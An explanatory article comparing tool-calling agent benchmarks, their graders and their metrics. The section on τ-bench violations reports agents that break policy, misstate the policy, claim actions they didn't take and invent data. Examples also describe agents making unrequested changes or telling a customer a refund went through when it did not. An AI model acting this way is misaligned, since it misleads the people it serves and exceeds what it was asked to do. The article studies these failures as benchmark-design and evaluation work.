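# Tool-calling agent benchmarks compared: verifiable answers, multi-step tasks and realistic APIs

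## What a tool-calling benchmark is made of

A tool-calling benchmark is a set of tasks that test whether a language model can get something done by calling software functions, such as looking up an order, changing a flight or adding an event to a calendar. A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, developers give it descriptions of functions, called tools, and write a program that runs the tools the model requests and returns the results to the model. The model and this program together are called an agent.

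*API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) and *ToolAlpaca* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) are two early works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has the agent handle customer service, working on a database and talking with a customer played by a language model. *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *TOUCAN* (Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues, 2025) often appear in the same comparisons, but they provide datasets of examples for training models rather than benchmarks. The benchmarks' designs differ enough that a 60% success rate on one can mean something very different from 60% on another.

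### A refund, step by step

Take an invented online shop whose support agent has two tools. `find_orders` takes a customer's email address and returns her orders. `refund_order` takes an order number and sends the money back. The model knows each tool only through its schema, a short structured description. For the refund tool it might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund a delivered order to the original payment method.",
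  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "order_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["order_id"]
  }
}
```

A tool call is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments, here `refund_order` with `order_id` set to `A-17`.

A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and she wants her money back. The agent asks for her email address and calls `find_orders` with it. The tool returns two orders, A-17 (the kettle) and A-18 (a lamp). The agent calls `refund_order` on A-17, receives a confirmation and tells the customer that the money is on its way. The trajectory is the full record of this attempt, including every message, tool call and tool response up to and including the final answer.

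The schema above follows the layout of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which servers describe tools to models and run them. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). A client program sends a `tools/list` request to get the schemas and a `tools/call` request to run a tool. If a call fails, for example because a date has the wrong format, the error comes back as a tool result so that the model can correct the argument and retry. The maintainers removed sessions in the version of 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026), so a server that has to remember a shopping basket now returns an identifier, which the model must include in later calls. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of the MCP developer kits a month. Benchmark builders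 therefore have many ready-made tools to choose from, but the protocol doesn't specify what a server uses to answer calls, which can be a live weather service or a toy database that is reset before each attempt.

### From an episode to a test

To turn the refund into a test, a benchmark designer has to specify the task, the starting state, the tools, the user, the grader and the metric. The task is the customer's goal plus any rules the shop imposes. The starting state is the content of the shop's database before the agent acts, and it should be identical for every agent. The tools are the two functions, perhaps alongside others that don't help with the task. Many benchmarks have no user beyond an opening request. Others have a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer from hidden instructions.

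The grader is the procedure that turns a trajectory into a pass, a fail or a score. It usually compares the trajectory with a ground truth, such as the expected calls, final database state or answer. The metric then combines the verdicts on all tasks into one number, and the choice of metric can change the result considerably. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on conversations of three requests each. The best agent resolved 69.6% of individual requests but completed only 39.8% of conversations without a failure.

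τ-bench illustrates all six parts. Its retail domain has a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, which the agent accesses through 15 tools, seven of which can change the data. In one task, the simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can't do both the return and the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The shop's rules allow only one correct outcome. The grader passes the attempt if the database ends up in exactly that state and the agent's messages contain both figures. Yao and colleagues report the average success rate and also pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks.

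### Three properties that vary separately

Most of the disagreement between designs concerns three properties.

Papers call a task verifiable if a program can compare the result with a ground truth, without relying on anyone's opinion.

A multi-step task needs several tool calls, and later calls usually use the results of earlier ones. The customer never mentions A-17, so the agent can get the number only from `find_orders`. A multi-turn task, by contrast, involves several exchanges between the agent and the user. If the customer gives her email address in her first message, the refund takes two dependent calls but only one message from her.

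Tool responses can come from a live service, a program running in a sandbox, or a language model. A sandbox is an isolated environment that can be reset and in which the tools really execute. If a language model generates the responses, the tool is a simulated tool.

Start from a version of the refund in which the tools run in a sandbox, the agent needs two dependent calls, and the grader checks that A-17 is refunded and everything else in the database untouched. Any one property can change while the others stay put:

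- Let the customer quote her order number. One call is now enough, with the same database and the same check.
- Let her ask the agent to "make this right", in a shop whose rules allow a refund, a replacement or a voucher. The agent still has to find the order before it can act on it, and the tools still execute. But several final states are now acceptable, and a person or another language model has to judge whether the agent chose sensibly.
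- Let a language model write the tool responses. The two steps remain. There is no longer a database to inspect, but a program can still check that the agent called `refund_order` on A-17.

So the properties are logically independent, but they are harder to combine in practice. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Firefly* that existing ways of generating tasks automatically give up either realism or verifiability, because responses invented by a language model often differ from those of the real service, and tasks written for real tools often have no reference answer. They instead called real MCP servers, recorded the responses, and then wrote questions whose answers were in the recordings. One question asks whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first, and by how many years. The tasks need three tool calls on average, and each task has a reference answer.

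The drawback was a narrow choice of tools. The filters kept 240 of roughly 3,000 servers. Among other things, they excluded any server that keeps state between calls or requires a login, which would rule out a refund system because it does both.

A verifiable task can also be wrong. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls a task valid only if it is both verifiable and correct, where correct means that the expected final state fits the user's instructions and can be reached from the starting state. If the answer key for the refund task mistakenly listed A-18, a program could still check answers instantly, but it would fail every agent that refunded the kettle.

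*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) draws a related distinction between outcome validity and task validity. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt exactly when the task has succeeded, which the mistyped answer key prevents. Task validity means that an agent succeeds exactly when it has the ability being tested. Suppose the refund task is meant to test whether an agent picks the right order, but the customer has only one order in the database. An agent that refunds whatever it finds will correctly pass, because the refund went through, but its score won't show whether it can pick the right order.

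### Benchmarks and training datasets

A benchmark has to score every attempt reliably, including failures, because leaving out the failures would give every model 100%. The makers of a training dataset can
 discard failed attempts as long as they have enough good examples. For APIGen-MT, Prabhakar and colleagues wrote new tasks for τ-bench's tools, let GPT-4o try each task up to three times, and kept only the trajectories that reached the expected result. They report a success rate of 67% for this stage.

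A training set can also be useful with an error rate that would make a benchmark unreliable. A human annotator checked 100 examples from the ToolAlpaca training set and found the actions and final output accurate in 80. Training on the set still raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score on unseen tools from 16% to 70%, as graded by GPT-4. If a fifth of a benchmark's reference answers were wrong, a flawless agent could score as little as 80%, and a model that had learned the same errors might score higher.

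API-Bank, like ToolAlpaca, contains both a test set and a training set, and the difference in cost between its two sets gives an idea of the price of more trustworthy data. People wrote the test dialogues at about $8 each, and Li and colleagues discarded 21.5% of the 400 they collected, which left 314. Discarding faulty tasks before any model is tested is good practice, unlike discarding models' attempts, which spoils a benchmark. They generated the training set with a chain of five prompted language models at about $0.10 per dialogue, and reviewers found 94 of 100 sampled dialogues usable.

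The figures in this table come from the five works themselves.

| Work | Year and kind | Size | Source of tool responses | Steps or turns | Form of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank, Li and colleagues | 2023; benchmark and training set | Test: 314 dialogues, 73 tools. Training: 1,888 dialogues, 2,138 tools | Test: programs, with web results frozen. Training: a language model | Test: about 2.4 calls and 2.9 turns per dialogue. Training: about 2.2 and 2.8 | Test: comparison with calls annotated by people, plus text overlap for replies. Training: filtering by a language model |
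| ToolAlpaca, Tang and colleagues | 2023; training set and small benchmark | Test: 100 cases on 10 simulated tools, 114 on 11 real ones. Training: 3,938 cases, 426 tools | Test: a language model or real services. Training: a language model | Training: 1.66 steps on average; 1,426 cases with several calls | Test: GPT-4 as judge, with a human reference answer. Training: simple filtering rules |
| τ-bench, Yao and colleagues | 2024; benchmark | 115 retail and 50 airline tasks; 15 and 13 tools | Programs working on a database | Multi-turn, with a simulated user | Final state of the database, plus required facts in the replies |
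| APIGen-MT, Prabhakar and colleagues | 2025; training dataset | 5,000 trajectories | τ-bench's programs | 7 tool calls and 6 user turns on average | Final state and replies; only successes kept |
| Toucan, Xu and colleagues | 2025; training dataset | 1,527,259 trajectories, 495 servers | Live MCP servers | Single-step and multi-step; 567,262 multi-turn | Filtering rules and a language-model judge |

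Other comparison tables contradict this one in places. Nearly all come from researchers presenting a competing benchmark or dataset. In Li and colleagues' table, API-Bank is the only entry with a tick in every column. The table gives the size of API-Bank's training set, 1,000 domains and 2,138 tools, while the test set covers 8 domains and 73 tools. Lu and colleagues also list API-Bank at its training size, and in their table Firefly is the only entry that is multi-step, verifiable and connected to real services.

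Their entry for ToolAlpaca is harder to defend. It has a cross for multi-step tasks, although more than a third of the training cases involve several calls, and a tick for real APIs, although a language model wrote the tool responses in all of those cases. The tick probably reflects the origin of the tools. Tang and colleagues took names and short introductions from a public list of real services, then had a language model write the documentation and simulate the services. This is a good reason to ask where the responses come from rather than whether the tools are "real".

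Sometimes the disagreement is only about terminology. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) describes τ-bench's environment as simulated, in the sense that a program imitates a shop, not that a language model writes the tool responses. It also classes API-Bank under "trace" grading, which matches an agent's calls against an expected series, although API-Bank's grader checks whether a call has the same effect on the database and returns the same result as the annotated one.

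Gholami and colleagues also present their own benchmark, but their table is the most careful of these. It counts API-Bank by its 314 test dialogues and separates tool steps from user turns, and they explain in an appendix how they counted each entry. They also concede that ToolTurns' much larger tool catalogue does not make its ground truth more reliable.

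## Checking the calls an agent makes

The most direct way to grade the refund is to look only at the agent's tool calls. Someone writes down the calls a competent agent would make (`find_orders` with the customer's email address, then `refund_order` with `A-17`), and a program compares them with the agent's actual calls. The comparison takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. Deciding which differences between two calls matter is the hard part.

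### API-Bank: running the calls and comparing the effects

Li and colleagues had engineers program 73 working tools for API-Bank, including a weather forecast and an image generator. Each evaluation starts with the tools' databases reset to their default contents. The grader compares the effects and results of the agent's calls with those of the annotators' calls, so the agent can write an argument differently as long as the tool treats both versions alike.

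The 314 test dialogues contain 753 calls, at three levels of difficulty:

- *Call* (214 dialogues): the prompt describes the available tools, and the model has to call the right one correctly.
- *Retrieve+Call* (50 dialogues): the model starts with nothing but a search tool. It sends a few keywords and gets back the description of the one tool that is closest in meaning, which it can then call. The user asks for one thing at a time.
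- *Plan+Retrieve+Call* (50 dialogues): the user makes one complex request, and the model has to work out a chain of searches and calls by itself.

The search tool was a response to the short prompts of 2023, which had no room for hundreds of tool descriptions.

API-Bank scores each call inside a dialogue that people wrote in advance. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2025) object in *TOOLSANDBOX* that this can't measure how an agent does in a conversation it has shaped itself. If the agent asks a confusing question or misreads a result, the next turn still follows the prewritten dialogue. That makes individual errors easy to find, but an agent that gets 90% of calls right in this test could still fail in a large share of real conversations.

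Programming the tools took 98 person-days, or about 1.3 per tool. The 400 dialogues originally collected cost less, about $3,200 in total, even though two students had to agree on each annotation and two more checked it.

A grader that compares returned results doesn't work with a live search engine, because the results may change from week to week. To keep the test repeatable, Li and colleagues recorded what each search in the test dialogues returned at one point in time and wrote those results into the tool. However, the recordings only cover the annotators' own searches, so an agent that words a sensible search differently may find nothing.

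The agent's replies to the user are checked much more crudely, with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that a reply shares, in the same order, with a reference reply. If the reference is "Your refund for the kettle is on its way", replacing "kettle" with "lamp" makes the reply wrong, but eight of the nine words still match, so it scores 0.89. "We have sent the money back for your kettle" is right but scores 0.22.

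### BFCL: comparing calls without running them

API-Bank needs a working program behind every tool. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, wanted a check that could scale to thousands of functions, so for most single-turn tasks they compare only the structure of the calls. The grader parses the model's output into an abstract syntax tree (AST), the kind of tree a compiler builds from program text. For a tool call, the tree has the function's name at the top and the arguments and their values underneath, without the spacing and punctuation between them.

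Suppose the shop has a third tool, `delivery_quote`, which takes a city, a number of items and, optionally, a delivery speed. A customer asks what it would cost to send two kettles to New York. BFCL keeps its references in separate files of possible answers, as NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluation Type* describes, and the entry for this invented task might look like this:

```json
{
  "delivery_quote": {
    "city": ["New York", "New York City"],
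    "items": [2],
    "speed": ["standard", ""]
  }
}
```

Each argument has a list of acceptable values, and an empty string in that list means that the model may leave the argument out. The grader first compares the function's name, then looks for missing required arguments and arguments that aren't in the schema. Finally, it checks each value's type and whether the value is on the list.

| Call | Verdict | Reason |
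|---|---|---|
| `delivery_quote(city="New York", items=2)` | Pass | The speed is optional |
| `delivery_quote(items=2, city="New York City")` | Pass | The order of named arguments doesn't matter |
| `delivery_quote(city="New York", items="2")` | Fail | Text where the schema requires an integer |
| `delivery_quote(city="New York", items=2, gift=False)` | Fail | The schema has no argument `gift` |
| `delivery_quote(city="NYC", items=2)` | Fail | "NYC" is not on the list |

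The last failure is the problematic one, because if the shop's program recognises "NYC", the customer gets the same quote. A grader that ran both calls and compared the results would find them identical. The benchmark's author can add "NYC" to the list, but only after thinking of it. Listing acceptable values in advance is manageable for numbers and order codes but close to hopeless for free text, such as a search query or the body of an email.

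The rules allow an integer where the schema asks for a decimal number and ignore spacing inside text values. But lists must be in the reference order, according to *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), and a request that needs several calls fails if any of them is wrong, so an agent asked for quotes for a kettle, a lamp and a toaster gets no credit if only two of its calls are correct.

BFCL also contains requests that none of the available functions suits, and the model passes by making no call. In another group of tasks, BFCL runs the function. For ordinary functions the grader checks the output, while for web services it checks that the response is valid and has the right structure, presumably because the values change.

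*Notation Matters* (2026), a study of compact formats for tool descriptions and calls, rates BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it uses, because BFCL's matcher avoids the cost and variance of a language-model judge. However, BFCL's multi-turn grader accepts only calls in Python syntax, so on those tasks the study could compress the tool descriptions but not the model's output.

### Later versions of BFCL, and their scores

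The second version of BFCL added functions and prompts from companies and hobbyists. The third added multi-turn tasks, some of which withhold a function or an argument that the agent needs, or place the request in a long context. In these tasks, the tools are programs that keep state, such as a file system. According to the documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, the grader compares that state at the end of each turn with the state the reference calls produce. Developers can therefore see in which turn an attempt went wrong, but an agent that makes a mistake in the second turn fails even if it repairs the mistake in the third.

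Version 4 adds web search, reading and writing a memory, and a test of whether a model copes with changes in format. For web searches, the Berkeley project's documentation, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, instructs testers to sign up for SerpAPI, a commercial search service, though they can switch providers by changing one function. API-Bank made the opposite choice. The searches are realistic, but two runs a month apart may work with different web pages, so this part isn't reproducible in the way the AST tasks are.

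LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed eight version 4 scores in May 2026. The highest was 72.9%, for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. All eight were self-reported, so they are not official leaderboard results. Stronger models have come out since.

Scores with the same name can cover different tests. The UK AI Security Institute's version of *BFCL* supports only one category of the benchmark, in which the model makes one call and the function runs. *Notation Matters* used a selection of about 2,040 tasks. The official software counts skipped categories as zero in the overall score, but an option for partial runs leaves missing tasks out of the average. Running half the benchmark can therefore produce a score that is far too low or one that looks complete, depending on the settings.

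### TRAJECT-Bench: grading the whole sequence

When a task takes several calls, a single pass or fail leaves out much of how the agent handled it. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives several scores instead. The benchmark has 5,670 requests and 1,228 tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace for web services. Some requests need several independent calls, and others need a chain in which each call uses the result of an earlier one. Requests with independent calls come in a simple wording that spells out what the user wants ("sort hotels by review score") and a hard one that only hints at it ("hotels with good record").

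Exact match requires the agent to have called precisely the reference tools, but looks only at their names. Inclusion is the share of reference tools that the agent called. A third metric, usage, compares the arguments. In the refund example, an agent that found the orders and then refunded the lamp would get full marks for exact match and inclusion, and only usage would reveal the mistake. A language-model judge separately decides whether the final answer agrees with the reference answer. These are some of the results for the hard wording:

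| Model | Exact match | Inclusion | Usage | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4 | 44.5% | 66.8% | 79.4% | 51.7% |
| GPT5-mini | 15.5% | 58.9% | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Claude-3.7 | 13.5% | 55.4% | 60.3% | 24.6% |

Claude-4 scored 84.6% on exact match with the simple wording, so most of its difficulty was in identifying which tools an indirect request required. Every model did worse on longer sequences, with the steepest drop between three and five tools.

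The separate metrics are most useful for finding the cause of a failure. In one experiment, He and colleagues gave Claude-4 the 20 tools that a search program had picked for each hard request, instead of every tool in the relevant domain. Final-answer accuracy fell from 51.7% to 26.4%, but that drop alone doesn't show what went wrong. Exact match fell to 3.1%, while usage fell only to 67.2%. The search program had found just 58.5% of the required tools, so the model often could not have made the right calls.

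The table also contains evidence against using exact match to measure success. GPT5-mini gave a correct final answer to 38.0% of the hard requests but matched the reference tools on 15.5%, so it answered at least 22.5% correctly without matching them. The judge may have been too generous in some of these cases, and in others the answer may already have been in the model's training data, a possibility He and colleagues raise. Some attempts will have failed exact match only because they included a harmless extra call.

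An agent can also call the right tools and still give a wrong answer. On the chained requests, Qwen3-235B matched the reference tools in 82.4% of attempts but answered only 79.1% correctly, so this happened in at least 3.3% of its attempts.

He and colleagues removed tools that did the same job, so that each request would have one correct set of tools. They kept closely related tools, and list confusing Spotify's search with YouTube Music's as a typical failure. Counting this as a failure is fair if the user named Spotify, but less clearly so if she only wanted to find a song.

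### ToolSandbox: fixing the events and leaving the path open

ToolSandbox, which comes from Apple, specifies only certain events and lets the agent get to them however it likes. In one scenario the user wants to send a text message from a phone whose cellular service is off. The scenario has four milestones:

1. The phone's settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent has called `search_contacts` with the right arguments.
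3. After both of these, the agent has called `send_message` with the right arguments.
4. After that, the message database contains a message with exactly the right phone number and roughly the right text.

The first two can happen in either order. An agent may also try to send the message, get an error, turn on the service and try again. The failed attempt doesn't lower its score, but a separate metric counts turns and so reflects wasted effort.

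A similarity measure scores each milestone from 0 to 1. The grader tries every way of matching milestones to conversation turns that keeps the required order, and uses the one with the highest average score. If the first three milestones match perfectly and the fourth, the text of the message, scores 0.8, the attempt scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.95.

There are also minefields, events that must not happen. In some scenarios a necessary tool is missing, for example one that returns the current time. An agent that calls `timestamp_diff` anyway, the tool for calculating the difference between two times, must have invented one of them. The final score is

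score = M × 1 if no minefield matches, and M × 0 otherwise,

where M is the milestone average. A single forbidden call wipes out everything else, however well the rest of the attempt went.

Penalizing forbidden calls favors agents that do very little. Among the 2024 models that Lu, Holleis and colleagues tested, GPT-4o had the best overall score, 73.0, but scored only 42.0 on the scenarios with missing information. Mistral-7B scored 29.8 overall but 76.8 on those scenarios. It often failed to call a tool when it should have, and an agent that makes no calls can't make a forbidden one. Lu, Holleis and colleagues call this a side effect of the scoring rather than a strength of the model, and I think scores in this category make sense only alongside those in the others.

 

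Milestones take a lot of work to write. Two experts produced all 1,032 scenarios, one writing them and the other playing the agent to test the milestones. Lu, Holleis and colleagues say that this takes many iterations and a deep knowledge of the tools, which makes the benchmark hard to enlarge. A milestone can also be too strict. If an agent found the phone number in an old message instead of calling `search_contacts`, the right person would still get the right text, but the attempt could lose up to a quarter of its score.

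### Other routes to the same result

Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Forethought*, collected cases of this kind from BFCL's multi-turn tasks. They were testing their own system, which plans tool calls with small models and rule-based checks, and had three annotators review the failures of every system they compared. In one task, the user wants to find a recent support ticket. The reference solution calls `get_ticket` with the ticket's number, but the agent called `get_user_tickets` and got a list that included the ticket. Both calls leave the same state, so the benchmark must have failed the agent by comparing the calls or what they returned.

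Some of their other examples are more debatable. In one, an agent asked to find files with "draft" in the name moved into the folder and searched there, while the reference searched from outside. The matches are the same, but the agent is now in a different folder, which could affect the next request. In another, the agent looked up the airport codes for Los Angeles and New York and logged in before booking a flight. The reference used the codes directly and did not log in. Bhat and colleagues consider the login necessary, although the user had already supplied an access token.

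The corrections raised every system's score and changed a few rankings. Claude Haiku 4.5 with Forethought scored below Claude Opus 4.7 alone under automatic grading, but above it after the review. Bhat and colleagues don't claim that the annotators were independent of the system's development, and nobody has audited the new labels, so it's sensible that they treat the automatic scores as primary. A related audit, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), disagreed with BFCL on 20% of 200 verdicts.

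Accepting more routes would deal with these cases, but a matching call doesn't show that the agent completed the task. An AST matcher accepts `refund_order(order_id="A-17")` without running it. The shop's program might reject the request because the refund period ended yesterday, and the agent might still tell the customer that her money is on its way.

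## Checking the final state of the environment

A final-state check ignores the agent's calls and compares the database after the attempt with the one a correct attempt would have left. If the task is to refund order A-17, for example, the agent passes if that order is marked as refunded and nothing else has changed.

### How τ-bench grades an attempt

Each τ-bench domain consists of a database, a set of tools and a written policy. Neither the agent nor the simulated user can see the database directly, so the agent learns about an order or a reservation only by calling a tool. The tools are deterministic Python functions, so the same call on the same data always has the same effect and returns the same result. Some tools only read data, such as the details of an order, while others write to the database, for example by cancelling an order or changing an address.

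The agent receives a policy document along with its tools. The policy covers who can have a refund, which bookings can change and what the agent must do before it changes anything. The tools enforce some of these rules by returning an error. Other rules exist only in the document, so a tool will carry out a cancellation that the policy forbids. The grader can detect this mistake because it changes the database.

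Behind each task are the simulated user's hidden instructions and an annotation. The annotation lists the write actions of a correct attempt, with their arguments, and any facts the agent has to tell the customer. Grading then works like this:

1. The program loads the starting database, and the agent and the simulated user talk until the conversation ends.
2. It sets the resulting database aside, loads a fresh copy of the starting database and runs the annotated write actions on that copy.
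3. It compares the two databases. If they are identical, r_action is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. It searches the agent's messages to the customer for each required fact. If all of them are there, r_output is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
5. The reward is r = r_action × r_output, so the attempt passes only if both parts are 1.

Mei Davis is the customer who can return her water bottle or exchange her pet bed and office chair, but not both. The return saves her $54.04 and the exchange only $41.64, so the annotation contains a single write action, the return of the bottle. The required facts are the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Here is how the grader would treat some possible attempts:

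| What the agent does | r_action | r_output | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the bottle and gives both figures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Looks up a dozen unrelated products first, then does the same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns the bottle but mentions only the $54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives both figures but makes the exchange instead | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Returns the bottle, gives both figures and also changes her address unasked | 0 | 1 | 0 |
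| Returns the bottle and gives both figures, but never asks her to confirm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The extra lookups in the second row don't affect the result because reading doesn't change the database. A grader that compares calls needs rules for which lookups are acceptable, but a grader that checks the final state doesn't. *SABER* (2025), a study of where agents go wrong on τ-bench, found that deviations in actions that don't change data have little or no effect on success. This is partly because the grader doesn't check those actions. A missed lookup causes a failure only if it leads to a wrong write or a missing figure.

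The agent can also phrase its replies freely, because τ-bench only searches them for the two figures, whereas API-Bank's word-overlap score penalizes a correct paraphrase. The search is crude, though. An agent passes even if it swaps the figures and tells Mei Davis she would save $41.64 on the return and $54.04 on the exchange, but it fails if it rounds them to the nearest dollar.

### Passes that break the rules

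Yao and colleagues acknowledge the weakness in the last row of the table, describing r = 1 as a necessary but not sufficient condition for success. The policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before it writes to the database, but processing a return without confirmation leaves the same records as processing it with confirmation.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to measure how often this sort of thing happens. They ran three models four times on each task and had GPT-5 read the transcripts, together with the policy and the answer key. It looked for six kinds of violation:

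- an action that breaks the policy
- a false statement about the policy
- a claim to have done something that the agent didn't do
- invented data, such as a made-up price
- disregard for what the customer said she wanted
- a question left unanswered

The "clean" columns below count only passes without any of these.

| Model | Retail, all passes | Retail, clean | Airline, all passes | Airline, clean |
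|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the passes contained at least one violation, depending on the model and domain. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 scores higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking under τ-bench's own grading, but lower when violations count against them.

Cao and colleagues manually reviewed all 131 flagged airline passes and confirmed roughly 94–95% of them for each model, so false alarms explain little of the gap. But they did not review the passes that GPT-5 left unflagged this way, so the figure doesn't measure how many violations GPT-5 missed, including those it committed as the agent.

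The size of the gap also depends on treating every violation as disqualifying, which Cao and colleagues list as a limitation. The database was correct in all of these attempts, so the violations were in the procedure or in what the agent told the customer. In the airline domain, false statements about the policy made up 48% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations, 30% of GPT-5's and 26% of Mistral-Large-3's. A customer who is told that her refundable ticket is non-refundable may lose money by believing it. A slightly wrong explanation of a refund that she receives anyway does less harm, but both errors count equally against the clean score.

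### One correct ending per task

The comparison in step 3 works only if each task has exactly one correct final database, but real customers often leave details open. A customer requesting a refund may not say which of two cards it should go to, and either would be fine with her. If the annotation has the first card and the agent picks the second, the databases differ and the attempt fails.

Yao and colleagues dealt with this by rewriting the instructions for the simulated user. They wrote a first version, ran an agent on the task repeatedly and read the trajectories. If reasonable attempts could leave the database in different states, they made the instructions more specific and ran the task again. This is why customers like Mei Davis have a fallback preference in case they can't have everything, and a rule for choosing between the options.

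The procedure missed some errors. According to *SABER*, wrong annotations and underspecified tasks make τ-bench scores artificially low, and its release includes a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for a cleaned set of the airline tasks lists some that were excluded because they refer to dates in the past, so no agent can do what the customer asks.

Trial runs also reveal only the alternative endings that the agent in the trials happens to find. A later, more capable model may find others, however carefully the trial runs are checked.

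### Agent-Diff: grading the changes

Pysklo and colleagues grade the final state too, but they test the changes instead of requiring one exact database. The 224 tasks in Agent-Diff use sandboxed copies of four office services: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project management and Google Calendar. Each copy keeps its data in tables, with one row per message, file or event. The grader takes a snapshot of every table before and after the attempt and computes three sets:

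Δ_add = T_after \ T_before

Δ_del = T_before \ T_after

Δ_mod = {(e, e′) : e.pk = e′.pk and e ≠ e′}

T_before and T_after are the contents of a table in the two snapshots, and the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". The primary key, pk, is the value that identifies a row, such as an order number. Δ_mod therefore pairs the old and new versions of every row that is in both snapshots but has different contents. Read literally, the first two formulas also include modified rows, because the new version is only in T_after and the old version is only in T_before. However, the descriptions of the three categories show that a row is meant to count as added or deleted only if its primary key appears in only one snapshot.

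For the broken kettle, the snapshots might look like this:

| Table and row | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `orders`, A-17 (kettle) | delivered | refunded |
| `orders`, A-18 (lamp) | delivered | delivered |
| `refunds`, R-1 | no such row | refund for A-17 |

The agent has added one row, modified one and deleted none. The task's author describes the expected changes as a list of assertions. In Agent-Diff's style, they could be:

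```json
[
  {
    "diff_type": "updated",
    "entity": "orders",
    "where": { "id": "A-17", "status": "refunded" },
    "expected_count": 1
  },
  {
    "diff_type": "added",
    "entity": "refunds",
    "where": { "order_id": "A-17" },
    "expected_count": 1
  }
]
```

Each assertion specifies a kind of change, a table, conditions on the row and the number of rows that should meet them. Both assertions hold in this example. The grader then applies a closed-world rule, under which every change in the database must either match an assertion or affect only fields the author has marked as ignored, such as a timestamp that changes whenever its row does. If the agent had also refunded the lamp, both assertions would still hold, but neither would cover the second refund, so the task would score zero.

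A condition can require an exact value or just a piece of text, so an agent that posts a message in Slack can choose its own wording as long as the message contains the meeting time. A whole-database comparison would need the exact message. However, a loose condition can also accept mistakes. For example, a check for "3 pm" would accept the message "The meeting is no longer at 3 pm".

Agent-Diff reports a pass rate and a score. The pass rate is the share of tasks in which every assertion holds and nothing else has changed. The score gives one point for each assertion that holds, so a task with ten assertions counts five times as much as a task with two. If eight of the ten hold but the agent has also deleted an unrelated file, it gets 0 points for the task. The two measures can rank models differently. Without API documentation, Grok 4.1 Fast scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Flash, 74.9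 against 73.8, but completed only 52% of the tasks, compared with 67% for Gemini 3 Flash. The pass rate is more useful to someone who wants finished work without checking it.

### Does τ-bench miss unrelated changes?

In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues set r_action to 1 only if the entire final database is identical to the expected one. An agent that returns Mei Davis's water bottle and also changes her address therefore fails. Cao and colleagues criticize this check for penalizing any change to the state. Pysklo and colleagues present the closed-world rule as an advance over τ-bench, which they mistakenly describe as checking only the target state and not whether the agent changed anything else.

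If anything, τ-bench is stricter than Agent-Diff, because it has no list of ignored fields. It doesn't need one because its tools are deterministic, so the same writes always produce the same records. The office services in Agent-Diff stamp each change with the current time, so no two runs would match exactly. Agent-Diff has the advantage of tolerating harmless differences and showing which rows changed, while a failed comparison of whole databases doesn't by itself show what went wrong.

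Both graders compare only the initial and final states, so neither detects a change that the agent makes and then undoes. An agent could invite the wrong people to an event, delete the event and create it again correctly, and the final tables might show only the correct event. In a real office, the wrong people would have received an invitation and a cancellation. Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications out of their copies of the services because the agent can't see them. That is reasonable for testing what an agent can do, but less so for testing whether it can safely be given access to someone's calendar.

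A final-state check also doesn't show whether the agent had good reasons for a change. One Agent-Diff task involves two copies of a text about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, one of them in the wrong folder. The agent has to delete the misplaced copy, read the other one and, if it mentions Argentina, add the tag "Latin_America". The grader's two assertions check only the deletion and the tag. An agent that correctly guesses the tag is needed and adds it without opening the file leaves the same database as one that reads the file first.

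### A permitted route that counted as a failure

A more capable model did find an ending that the task writers had not planned for. Anthropic's November 2025 announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, describes a task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which a distressed customer wants to change his flights. He has a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy doesn't allow him to change, so the agent is expected to refuse and leave the reservation as it is.

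Claude Opus 4.5 used another rule, which lets any reservation, including basic economy, move to a different cabin as long as the flights stay the same. Its plan was to upgrade the ticket to economy first and then change the flights, which economy tickets allow. The customer would pay more and get the dates he needed. The attempt failed because the grader counted only an unchanged reservation as correct.

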